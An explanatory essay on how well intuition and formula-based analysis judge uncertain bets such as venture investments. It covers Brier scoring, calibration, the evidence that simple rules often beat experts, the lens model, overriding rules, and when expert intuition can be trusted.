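# Intuition and systematic analysis in judging uncertain bets, and how to test an investor's judgement

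## What it means to judge an uncertain bet well

An uncertain bet is a commitment of money, effort or reputation whose result depends on events that nobody can yet observe. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young private companies, make such bets, as do stock pickers. People who put probabilities on elections or wars do something similar. Some of these judges trust an intuition trained over years, while others follow written rules or statistical models. Researchers have compared the two approaches for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the work back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess compared a simple tally of facts about prisoners with the opinions of prison psychiatrists to see which better predicted success on parole. A further problem with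 investors is that most of them make few bets and wait years for the results, so luck may explain their records about as well as skill does.

Suppose an early-stage investor sees 100 start-ups in a year and has money for five. Ten of the 100 will succeed, but nobody knows which ten. Success means a return multiple (money returned divided by money invested) of at least five, and the other 90 lose everything. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but they make this investor less selective than real ones. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that the average firm screens 200 companies a year and invests in four.

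### Gathering information and combining it

Intuition is a judgement reached without steps that the judge could write down and another person could repeat. Systematic analysis is a judgement reached by a stated procedure, such as a checklist, a scorecard or a statistical model. Neither definition depends on how long the judge thinks or how good the answer is. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe intuitive judgements as ones that come to mind on their own, without awareness of the cues that prompt them. They adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory and the memory supplies the answer. A chess master spots a promising move this way, and an investor may warm to a founder in the same way.

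Many investors report working like this. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, almost half of the venture capitalists said they often made a gut decision to invest on first meeting a company's management team. That figure leaves out anyone who spends six weeks on analysis and then goes with their gut.

An investor of that last sort is doing two jobs, which the psychologist Paul Meehl separated in a 1954 book: gathering information about a case and combining it into a prediction. Mechanical combination uses a fixed rule, so the same information always produces the same prediction. In holistic combination, which the older literature calls "clinical", a person combines the information in their head. Grove and Meehl count case conferences as clinical, so a partners' meeting that ends in a consensus is also holistic combination, even if the partners consult spreadsheets.

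Any kind of information, including subjective impressions, can be combined either by formula or by judgement. Grove and Meehl cite a scale that Wittman built in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Several of its 30 items were highly interpretive psychiatric judgements, but the scale combined them with fixed weights. An investor could similarly rate each founder from 1 to 5 by feel and let a formula add the rating to figures for sales growth and market size. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at venture firms that make heavy use of AI, and found roughly the reverse arrangement. Software gathers and organises the material, and often ranks companies for a first cut, but people make the final decision by conviction and gut feeling, which in Huang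 and Pearce's account already blends analysis with intuition.

The separation matters because a person can be good at one job and bad at the other. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression model combined them.

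A sensible investor can use both intuition and systematic analysis as inputs, and can learn from both over a career, but has to follow one of them when a formula's final result and a final gut verdict disagree about a start-up. Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental school applicant who is predicted to do well by an equation but poorly by an admissions committee. The school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

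### Good decisions and good outcomes

If an investor picks five start-ups at random, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 42%. Some years later, the investor may therefore have a success that involved no judgement.

Decision theorists grade a decision by what the decision maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote Edwards's remark that every real decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. Their experiments showed that people find it hard to judge decisions this way. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, along with the odds and the result. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable)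 to 3 (clearly correct). Although the physician knew the same things in both versions, their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found a larger gap, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. Some of the increase may be due to the design, because the original students saw both versions and could remember their earlier answers, whereas each later participant saw only one. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

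Outcomes are still indirect evidence of how good a decision was, and Baron and Hershey describe two ways to use them. Someone who does not know what the decision maker knew can infer a little from the result, since disasters follow careless decisions more often than careful ones. People can also learn something about the odds from the results of a run of similar decisions, as they would by drawing repeatedly from an unfamiliar deck of cards. A pension fund that invests with a venture capitalist is poorly placed to judge the decisions either way, because it sees little of the reasoning and only a handful of results.

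### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is easier to grade than a decision if the forecaster states a number. The natural starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all similar cases. For the 100 start-ups, it is 10%. An investor who cannot tell the start-ups apart should give each a 10% chance.

The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist who introduced it. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a success coded as 1 and a failure as 0:

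Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Give every start-up 10%, and each of the ten successes adds 0.9² = 0.81, while each of the 90 failures adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 9.0, and dividing by 100 gives 0.090. (The version in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large.)

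Now suppose the investor can tell the start-ups apart to some extent, and gives 20 of them a 30% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance. Six of the 20 succeed, and so do four of the 80. The first group adds 6 × 0.49 + 14 × 0.09 = 4.2 and the second adds 4 × 0.9025 + 76 × 0.0025 = 3.8, so the score is 8.0 / 100 = 0.080.

This investor has two separate virtues. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: six in 20 is 30%, and four in 80 is 5%. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews ways of splitting the Brier score into such components. One of them, due to the meteorologist Murphy, amounts to this:

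Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration penalty − discrimination credit

Here b is the base rate, 0.1, so b(1 − b) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090, which no forecaster can change. The penalty and the credit both depend on grouping the start-ups by the forecast they received. The penalty is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual success rate, averaged over all 100 start-ups. The credit is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the base rate, averaged the same way.

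| Forecasts for the 100 start-ups | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 20% for all | 0.010 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 30% for 20 of them, 5% for 80 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 70% for the same 20, 5% for 80 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.112 |

The 10% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing. Meteorologists say such a forecaster has "no skill", though Yates points out that this is a little unfair, because getting the base rate right takes knowledge. A banker, for example, could state a sensible default rate for personal loans when most other people could not.

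The overconfident investor in the last row sorts the start-ups exactly as well as the one above and would back the same five, yet scores worse than someone with no opinion about any of them. Yates makes the same point with two imaginary market analysts. When Analyst A gives a 20% chance of a rise, prices rise 20% of the time, and when A gives 70%, they rise 70% of the time. Prices always rise when Analyst B says 20% and never when B says 70%. B's Brier score would be very poor, but a client who knew B's record could make a lot of money by betting against B's forecasts. Yates concludes that discrimination is the more fundamental skill and that researchers have paid too much attention to calibration. That seems right for picking start-ups, though the client would need a long record before relying on this strategy.

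A small difference in Brier score can go with a large difference in what an investor earns. The drop from 0.090 to 0.080 is an 11% improvement on the base-rate forecaster, and it comes from a sorting that triples the success rate among the favoured 20.

### Choosing and staking

Even an excellent forecaster may choose badly, because a good choice also depends on how much each success would pay. Suppose start-up A has a 30% chance of returning five times the money, start-up B has a 5% chance of returning 60 times, and each returns nothing if it fails. A is more likely to succeed, but its expected return multiple is 1.5, while B's is 3.0. This matters in venture capital, where returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme outcomes make up most of the total.

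Return multiples are also the measure that venture capitalists use most. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 63% of respondents used them to evaluate investments, and the average multiple they required was 5.5. If a success pays that multiple and a failure pays nothing, backing start-ups at the 10% base rate returns 0.55 for every unit invested, a loss of 45%. Backing them from the group with a 30% success rate returns 1.65, a gain of 65%, and the difference is due entirely to better discrimination.

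An investor must also decide how much to stake. Putting the whole fund into B has an expected multiple of 3.0 and a 95% chance of losing everything. Splitting it equally among five independent start-ups like B keeps the same expected multiple but lowers the chance of losing everything to 77%. Calibration matters a good deal for deciding how much to stake, though it hardly mattered for ranking the start-ups. An investor who puts the chance of success at 70% when it is really 30% may pick well and still go broke by betting too much on each pick.

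### Skill compared with what?

Selection skill is the ability to choose better bets than a stated benchmark, given the same candidates and information. Kahneman and Klein point out that poker and bridge players can get better at finding favourable bets, though no given bet is guaranteed to succeed. An investor who backs five start-ups at random from the favoured 20 will still pick no successes about 13% of the time.

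Each part of the definition rules out a common mistake. The benchmark guards against mistaking the returns of a whole industry for an investor's skill. Gompers and colleagues found that 93% of venture capitalists expected to beat the public stock markets, but 71% were similarly optimistic about the venture capital industry as a whole. If the whole industry beats the stock market, an investor with merely average judgement beats it too. A better test of selection would compare the investor with a random draw, a simple formula or a rival investor with access to the same start-ups.

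The candidates matter because some pools are easier to forecast than others. Yates imagines two diagnosticians. The first has a Brier score of 0.13, and 10% of their patients had the disease. The second has a score of 0.23, and 45% of their patients had it. Stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.09 in the first pool and 0.2475 in the second. So the first diagnostician did worse than a constant guess, despite the better (lower) score, and the second did slightly better than one. For the same reason, comparing the raw results of two investors with different deal flow (the stream of start-ups that come to them) shows very little about which of them has better judgement.

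Similarly, an investor who hears from a friend that a start-up has just signed a large customer has information that the benchmark does not reflect. Gathering such information may be a real and lucrative ability, but it is different from judging a bet well.

An ability also has to last. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes Meehl's remark that only a study over time could show whether a "good" clinician is reliably good or just the "momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers.

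### Two investors with identical picks

Suppose two investors look at the same 100 start-ups and back the same five. One chose by intuition, while the other entered facts about each company into a formula and took the five highest scores. Do they have the same skill?

No result from this batch can distinguish the two investors, because both will gain or lose the same amount against any benchmark. There are about 75 million ways to choose five start-ups from 100, so two people who match on all five are almost certainly responding to the same features, or to features that tend to occur together. Their agreement doesn't show that the features are good ones, since both investors may be following the same fashion.

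Two investors who pick the same five start-ups don't necessarily think alike. Dawes uses Hoffman's word "paramorphic" for a model that reproduces a judge's choices without describing the mental process behind them. A weighted sum can match someone's picks even if that person made them without weighing any factors. The five shared picks are also limited evidence of skill, which concerns what each investor would do with start-ups that neither has seen yet.

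Both investors could provide more revealing evidence by stating probabilities for all 100 start-ups, since they may disagree widely about the 95 they turned down. They could also judge the same companies again months later, with the names changed. The formula will give the same totals from the same inputs, but Kahneman and Klein note that human judges often reach different conclusions when they see identical information twice. The most useful cases would be those in which the usual signs conflict, such as an impressive founder with poor sales or an awkward one with excellent sales. If the two investors disagree about those cases, the later results can begin to show who was right.

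As long as the intuitive investor and the one using a formula make the same picks, whether they have skill depends on the benchmark. Compared with random selection, both have skill if their picks keep doing better over many batches. Compared with the formula, the intuitive investor shows skill only if they start to depart from it and their picks turn out better than the ones they replace. The comparison with the formula is the one that matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the intuition, because anyone can run a formula at little cost. But if the formula includes a rating of the founders that only one gifted person can supply, part of the skill still belongs to that person.

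## Why simple rules often predict better than experts

Researchers have compared formulas with psychologists, doctors, parole boards and admissions committees, and the experts have rarely come out ahead.

### The evidence

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by formula with predictions made by judgement. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well in every one. (Meehl gave one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.)

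In one of these studies, published in 1943, Sarbin compared statistical forecasts and college counsellors' forecasts of the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. According to Meehl's account, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a clerk made the statistical forecasts by putting each student's aptitude test score and high-school record into an equation. The counsellors had the same two numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They forecast the women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, but the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in the men's grades.

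Wittman's scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy beat psychiatrists by a much wider margin. Weighted by the number of patients in each group, Grove and Meehl's figures show that the scale correctly predicted the results for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The psychiatrists probably had an unfair advantage, because hospital staff also judged how well the treatment had worked.

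Grove and four colleagues later gathered all the studies they could find, 136 in total, that compared the two methods on questions of health or human behaviour. In their full report, published in 2000, they put the average advantage of mechanical combination at about 10%. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better in a study if its advantage was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the human judges did better in eight, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64.

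The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that the human judges often had. In most of the 136 studies, the judges had all the information used in the formula and more, and no study gave the formula more information than the judges. More experience or training made little difference to the judges' accuracy.

In almost half of these studies, the formula and the experts did about equally well, so the reason to use the formula is often its low cost. The review covered only predictions about health and human behaviour, which excluded stock prices.

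Hiring is closer to what an early-stage investor does when judging a founder. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula used much the same information about applicants. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

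| Outcome | Samples | Judgement | Formula | Formula, strict estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula has two columns because weights fitted to one group of people partly reflect chance patterns in that group, so they predict less well for the next. The strict estimate assumes that an employer works out the weights once and never updates them. The formula then loses its advantage for promotion but keeps most of it for job performance. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that a firm hiring 30% of its applicants would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if it combined the information by judgement instead of using the formula.

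### The lens model

Experts can predict less accurately than a formula even when they have at least as much information. Researchers usually analyse why with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s. In this model, a judge cannot see the outcome but can see several cues (pieces of information) related to it. Each cue has a true weight, which is its weight in the best prediction of the outcome, and a weight that the judge gives it. Researchers estimate the true weights by regressing the outcomes on the cues, and the judge's weights by regressing the judgements on the same cues.

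Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation that connects the two:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ (achievement) is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ (predictability) is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It limits what any weighted sum of these cues can achieve.
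- Rₛ (consistency) is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is 1 if the judge applies the same weights every time.
- G (knowledge) is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights are in the same proportions as the true ones.
- C (unmodelled knowledge) is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to be right when departing from their usual weights.

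Suppose an investor rates start-ups on three cues: sales growth, the founder's track record and the size of the market. The cues are on a common scale and unrelated to one another. Their correlations with the companies' eventual success are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 (invented numbers), so the true weights are in the proportion 2:1:1.

The best weighted sum has a correlation with success of Rₑ = √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.49. Our investor gives founders too much weight, using 1:2:1, which makes G equal to 5/6. The investor is also inconsistent, with an Rₛ of 0.7, so the three cues account for only about half of the variation in their ratings. The rest comes from factors such as mood or the company they saw just before. If C is zero, the investor's achievement is 5/6 × 0.49 × 0.7, or about 0.29.

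| Method | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| True weights (2:1:1) | 0.49 |
| Equal weights (1:1:1) | 0.46 |
| The investor's weights, applied consistently (1:2:1) | 0.41 |
| The investor | 0.29 |

The wrong weights reduce this investor's accuracy by 0.08, and inconsistency reduces it by another 0.12. The wrong weights can also change a decision. For example, if a start-up's sales growth is one standard deviation above average, its founder is one below, and its market is average, it scores above average with the true weights but below average with the investor's.

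The investor's departures from their usual weights may be insights, in which case C would be above zero. C would have to reach about 0.20 for the investor to do as well as their own weights applied consistently. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of 0.08, which would raise the investor's achievement only to 0.34.

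### Replacing judges with models of themselves

The third row of the table describes a real technique in which a researcher asks an expert to judge a number of cases, fits a regression to the judgements, and then uses the regression in place of the expert. The regression is fitted without outcome data, so it can capture only what the expert already does. It can still predict better than the expert because it applies the expert's weights consistently. In the equation, Rₛ becomes 1 and the expected gain is G × Rₑ − rₐ.

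Dawes reviews several studies that tried this. He and Corrigan also tested models with random weights that kept only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They built 10,000 such models for each study. The table gives average correlations with the outcome for three of the studies.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
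|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The models beat the judges each time, but random weights did about as well as the models or better. So the judges' particular weights seem to have added very little accuracy. The judges knew whether each cue raised or lowered the expected outcome, and applying that knowledge consistently was enough to predict better than they did.

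Dawes compared individual judges with the simple rules where he could, to check the common objection that the researchers must have picked poor judges or that averages conceal a few brilliant ones. Of the 29 clinical psychologists in the first study, five beat the equal weights and none beat the fitted ones. None of the judges in the Illinois study beat the equal weights.

The gains from this technique look small for professionals. Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, and the model of the judge did better than the judge in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In one of the studies, 38 professional security analysts predicted the returns on 30 securities from financial profiles, and the gain was also 0.03. An investment firm probably shouldn't expect much from a model of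 its own partners. A rule fitted to actual outcomes may help more, because it can also correct how much weight the partners give each piece of information.

Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and gave them five financial ratios for each firm. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. This was the only published case Dawes knew of in which such models did not beat the people they were based on. Goldberg then rescaled some lopsided ratios, refitted the models, and found that 72% of the models beat their officers. But a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

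### Why equal weights do so well

Equal weights lost very little in the start-up example, and this is common. Dawes illustrates why with two unrelated cues, X and Y. If one person counts X double and another counts Y double, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80. Accuracy changes slowly as the weights move away from the best set, which decision theorists call a flat maximum.

There is a formula for how well equal weights will do. If k cues on a common scale have correlations r₁ to rₖ with the outcome, and their average correlation with one another is r̄, then

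correlation of the equal-weight sum with the outcome = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

For the three start-up cues, this is 0.8 / √3 = 0.46. The formula gives a higher value when the added cues are related to the outcome but not to each other.

Fitted weights also need data. Dawes reports that they start to beat equal weights on new cases only when there are 15 or 20 past cases for each cue. An investor with ten cues would need 150 to 200 past start-ups with known outcomes, while equal weights need none. In the study of psychiatric patients, which had 861 cases and 11 cues, fitted weights easily beat equal weights.

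Burgess's 1928 parole tally was an equal-weight rule that gave one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl report that the prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided.

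Equal weighting makes sense only if the cues are on the same scale. An investor who adds sales growth in percent to a founder rating out of five in effect ignores the founder. This may partly explain why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas. The investor also needs to know whether each cue is a good or bad sign, which is harder for some cues, such as a founder's earlier bankruptcy.

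### Recht's argument

Recht argues that a statistical rule wins almost by definition once people agree on how to keep score. His argument has four premises:

1. Each case ends in one of a few possible outcomes, such as success or failure.
2. The information about each case is machine-readable, the expert and the rule both have it, and cases with identical information get identical predictions.
3. A fixed measure, such as the Brier score, grades each prediction, and the forecaster's result is the average grade.
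4. Future cases resemble past ones.

Now sort the cases into groups with identical information. Let group x contain nₓ of the N cases, let qₓ be the fraction of them that succeed, and let pₓ be the prediction for the group. If S(p, 1) is the grade for predicting p when the case succeeds, and S(p, 0) the grade when it fails, then

average grade = Σ (nₓ/N) × [qₓ × S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(pₓ, 0)]

The success rate qₓ is the only fact about the group's outcomes in the brackets, so the best prediction depends only on that rate and the choice of measure. Under the Brier score, the best prediction is qₓ. If the future resembles the past, the natural estimate of qₓ is the success rate among earlier cases with the same information, and using that estimate to predict is a statistical rule.

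Suppose 20 start-ups look identical on paper, and six of them will succeed. Predicting 30% for each gives a Brier score of 0.21. An investor whose feelings about them are unrelated to the outcome might instead give half of them a 50% chance and the other half 10%. The average forecast is still 30%, but the expected score worsens to 0.25.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that a given rule will beat a given expert. An expert who knew the success rates could match the rule. With many cues, most groups contain one past case or none, so the rule must estimate the rates indirectly, and may do so badly. The second premise also assumes that the expert notices nothing the data leave out. Here the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because most of Grove's human judges had extra information and still rarely beat the rules.

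### Do the premises hold for investments?

Scoring by averages suits investment well because a fund's return is itself an average of the returns on its bets, weighted by the money in each. Recht worries that averages neglect the individual. This is a serious concern when the individual is a patient or a defendant, but a pension fund has no reason to care which start-up its returns came from.

The premise that there are only a few possible outcomes fits investing less well. Investors can define success as returning five times the money, but their actual returns range from nothing to many times the stake. The grouping argument still works for returns, because the best choice is then the group with the highest average return. But that average is much harder to estimate than a success rate. The start-ups in the earlier example had a 5% chance of returning 60 times the money. In a sample of 100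 of them, the standard error on the success rate is about two percentage points, so the estimated return multiple would be 3.0 give or take 1.3.

Whether the information is machine-readable depends on the investment. Listed companies publish accounts, but a start-up with no sales offers little beyond its pitch and its team. Someone can still turn impressions into ratings, as Wittman's psychiatrists did, and Recht points out that large language models can now process material that older software could not.

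The weakest premise is that the future resembles the past. Recht notes that statistical rules become less accurate over time, and that technology companies keep retraining theirs for this reason. A venture investor can't retrain a rule quickly because results take years, so the rule is always based on companies founded in an earlier market.

Kuncel and colleagues answer a similar objection, that jobs change over time. They say that the main dimensions of managers' jobs have stayed stable for decades, that weighted sums lose little accuracy when the weights change unless a cue reverses direction, and that an expert who sees a change coming can put new weights into the formula. The first reply may not apply to start-ups, since a cue that pointed to success in one boom could point to failure in the next. The other two do apply, and the third seems the most useful because it lets an investor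 act on a hunch about the market while still scoring every company the same way.

### Doctors who held their own

Rules have done less well against doctors. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, collected 31 studies in which rules and doctors assessed the same patients. They included only rules that had been derived statistically and then tested on a new population. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed diagnoses in a similar proportion of the patients they declared healthy, though the rule raised fewer false alarms in nine of the 36. The rule missed a smaller proportion in two comparisons, but raised more false alarms, and missed a larger proportion in eight. Fewer false alarms made up for the extra missed diagnoses in only two of those eight.

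Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences arise because each method uses a different threshold for suspecting disease. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, the rule detected 96% of the clots and the doctors detected 71%. But the rule classified only 24% of the patients as free of a clot, compared with 67% for the doctors. The rule's higher detection rate seems to come more from a lower threshold than from a better ability to distinguish patients with clots from those without. Thresholds are a less convincing explanation for the six comparisons in which the rule did worse without any offsetting advantage.

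These results are evidence that a rule can do worse than an expert. The doctors had some advantages that judges in older studies often lacked, which may explain part of the difference. They could examine the patient, and in 33 of the 46 comparisons they had to collect information in a structured way, which is similar to using a rule because the doctor records the relevant signs one by one before making a judgement.

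### Whose expertise is in the rule?

Another objection is that the rules owe their success to experts, who chose the cues and often rated them too. This is true, and Dawes agrees. He thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He gives the example of chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider. Even the models with random weights depended on people to say whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

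The evidence for rules still leaves a role for experts. It suggests that a venture firm should use its partners to find cues and rate founders, then combine these inputs with a formula. How good the partners' ratings can become depends partly on whether they get the chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Investors may feel they often know something similar, such as that a founder is about to resign.

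Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he thought their exceptions needed checking like any other prediction. In a passage that Recht quotes, he responds to a clinician who says that a case is different by asking, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". To answer that, we have to check how often the clinician has been right when saying so.

The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost decides the outcome. Most reasons for overriding a rule are weaker. Suppose a rule sorts start-ups into two groups, one with a 30% chance of success and one with a 5% chance, and all successes pay the same. Private information justifies replacing a company from the first group with one from the second only if it raises the second company's estimated chance from 5% to more than 30%. By Bayes' rule, that takes a fact about eight times as common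 among successes as among failures. A signed contract with a huge customer might qualify, but a founder's charm probably wouldn't.

Dawes argues that it is unfair for a committee to admit a low-scoring applicant because of some special talent, since this turns away a higher-scoring applicant who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The same one-sided search can also make judgements less accurate, as when an investor looks for good news about a favourite company but not about the alternatives.

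The evidence on how overrides work in practice is mostly indirect. The low average for C suggests that departures from a judge's usual weights add little, but it doesn't show what happens when experts see a rule's answer and override it only occasionally. The medical comparisons don't settle this either, since only five of the 46 involved doctors who could consult the rule and overrule it. Sanders and colleagues also warn that rules may perform differently when used to support judgement.

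Kuncel and colleagues suggest compromises for employers who won't give up judgement altogether. A formula could screen out most applicants before people choose among the rest, or experts could start from the formula's score and make limited adjustments. They also recommend averaging the opinions of several raters, since this cancels some of the inconsistency. They want researchers to test these proposals, and give no figures for how well any of them works.

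They also suggest that experts write down their reasons whenever they depart from the formula's score. An investor who did this would have the record that Meehl asked for, provided they also tracked the companies the rule would have chosen instead. But someone who overrides the rule twice a year will have only 20 cases after a decade, and the most recent will not have results yet.

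## When intuition can be trusted

Fire commanders, intensive-care nurses and chess masters make quick judgements that seem to serve them well, and the psychologists who study them think more highly of experts than Meehl did. Gary Klein, one of the best known, began by studying fire crews in the 1980s. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. Klein and Kahneman later worked together to identify the conditions under which an expert's intuition can be trusted, which investors meet rather poorly.

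### Intuition as recognition

A commander at a burning building has no time to list and compare every option. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found that commanders usually considered just one, though Klein had expected them to compare two. The researchers interviewed commanders about unusual fires that had demanded expertise, and examined 156 decisions. They saw signs of comparison in fewer than 12% of these decisions. In over 80%, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew how to respond to it.

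Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the situation, and a plausible action comes to mind intuitively. They then check it deliberately by imagining carrying it out, and go ahead if it seems to work. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan, and if they can't fix it, they move on to the next most plausible action.

In *Expertise*, Collins reproduces Klein's most famous example. A lieutenant leads his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire, but the water has less effect than it should. He feels that something is wrong, without knowing what, and orders everyone out. The floor collapses moments later.

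Simon's account of intuition as recognition helps explain the lieutenant's feeling. Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

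These studies are better evidence of how experts think than of how often they are right. Few people would retell the story of a lieutenant who evacuated a house if the floor had not then collapsed. Researchers in Klein's school also tend to identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, whereas those in Meehl's compare experts with the best available formula. An expert whom colleagues respect can easily do worse than the formula.

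### Intuition as a source of bias

Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied intuitions that come from mental shortcuts instead of experience. In their first study, they asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments needed. The researchers' intuitive answers were poor, even though they knew the relevant rules. This suggests that people may also be poor at judging by feel whether an investor's record is long enough to mean something.

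One common short cut is to answer an easier question than the one asked. Kahneman and Klein use the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. When people guess her average grade, they tend to choose one that is as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so the best guess is much closer to average. If we measure the cue and the outcome in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction is

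predicted outcome = correlation × cue

Suppose a founder's pitch is two standard deviations better than average, and the correlation between pitch quality and later success is 0.3 (an invented figure). The investor should expect the company to be 0.6 standard deviations better than average. An investor who predicts by matching will expect the company to be as far above average as its pitch, which is two standard deviations.

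Another bias is anchoring, in which a number someone has just heard pulls their estimate towards it. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 will then estimate its price about $35,000 higher than people asked the same question about $30,000. A start-up's asking price could affect an investor in the same way.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

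Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, but their 2009 paper sets out two conditions that they both think skilled intuition requires:

- **Valid cues.** The situation must contain information with a stable relation to what happens next. Cue validity is the strength of that relation. The expert need not be able to name the cues.
- **A chance to learn them.** The expert needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

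Neither condition requires certainty. Poker meets both because its odds are stable and each hand ends soon. However, Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of picking individual stocks as close to zero.

The conditions fit an earlier review by Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

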